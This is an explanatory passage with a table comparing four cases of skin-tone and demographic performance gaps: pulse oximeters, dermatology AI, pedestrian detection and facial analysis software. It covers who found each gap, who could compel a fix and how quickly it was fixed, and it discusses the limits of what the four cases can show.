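| | Pulse oximeters | Dermatology AI | Pedestrian detection | Facial analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1987 in patients, 1990 addressed to makers | Warning in 2018, gap measured by 2022 | 2019 | Private warning in 2017, published in 2018 |
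| Who found it | Hospital doctors | Dermatologists and university researchers | University researchers | University researchers |
| Public test by group | Yes, in laboratories, but with no official limit in force | Yes, on image sets with few cancers on dark skin | Yes, for research models; for cars, only track tests with child and adult dummies | Yes, until the auditors withdrew the photographs |
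| Who can compel a fix | FDA for new medical devices, nobody for wellness products | FDA; in Britain, the NHS as buyer | US road safety regulator, through its braking rule | Nobody at the time; EU authorities for some uses from December 2027 |
| Time to first corrected product | About 36 years | None shown | None shown | 66 days |
| Sense of "closed" met | Benchmark, for some models; new products, by makers' claims only | Benchmark, for research models | None for the age gap | Nearly closed on the original photographs for two of three products, and so in their online services |

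The table's 36 years run from 1990 to Medtronic's and Philips's announcements, but some oximeters may have worked equally well on all skin tones long before that, without their makers saying so. The last column covers only software that guesses gender. In the same field, the gap in police face-matching software reopened when forces lowered the match threshold.

The four cases can't show whether public naming speeds up repairs. Auditors had named the facial analysis companies in the last column, and those companies repaired their products fastest. But facial analysis was also unusually easy to repair, and testing it took photographs instead of blood samples or biopsies. Because only one of the four cases had a quick repair, any trait unique to that case explains the speed equally well. The column also doesn't prove that compulsion is unnecessary, since the companies that nobody could compel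 also had the products that were easiest to fix.

The table also includes only gaps that someone measured, published and drew attention to. If a company found a gap in its own tests and corrected it before launch, it probably left no public record, so the table may make companies look slower than they are. Gaps that nobody has looked for are missing too.

Researchers could learn more about causes by studying many products of one kind, starting with the 34 oximeters that a laboratory has already compared. If the models that their makers tested on more dark-skinned volunteers had smaller gaps, that would be evidence that the testing rules matter. The gaps are on record, but for most models the makers have not published who was in the test group.
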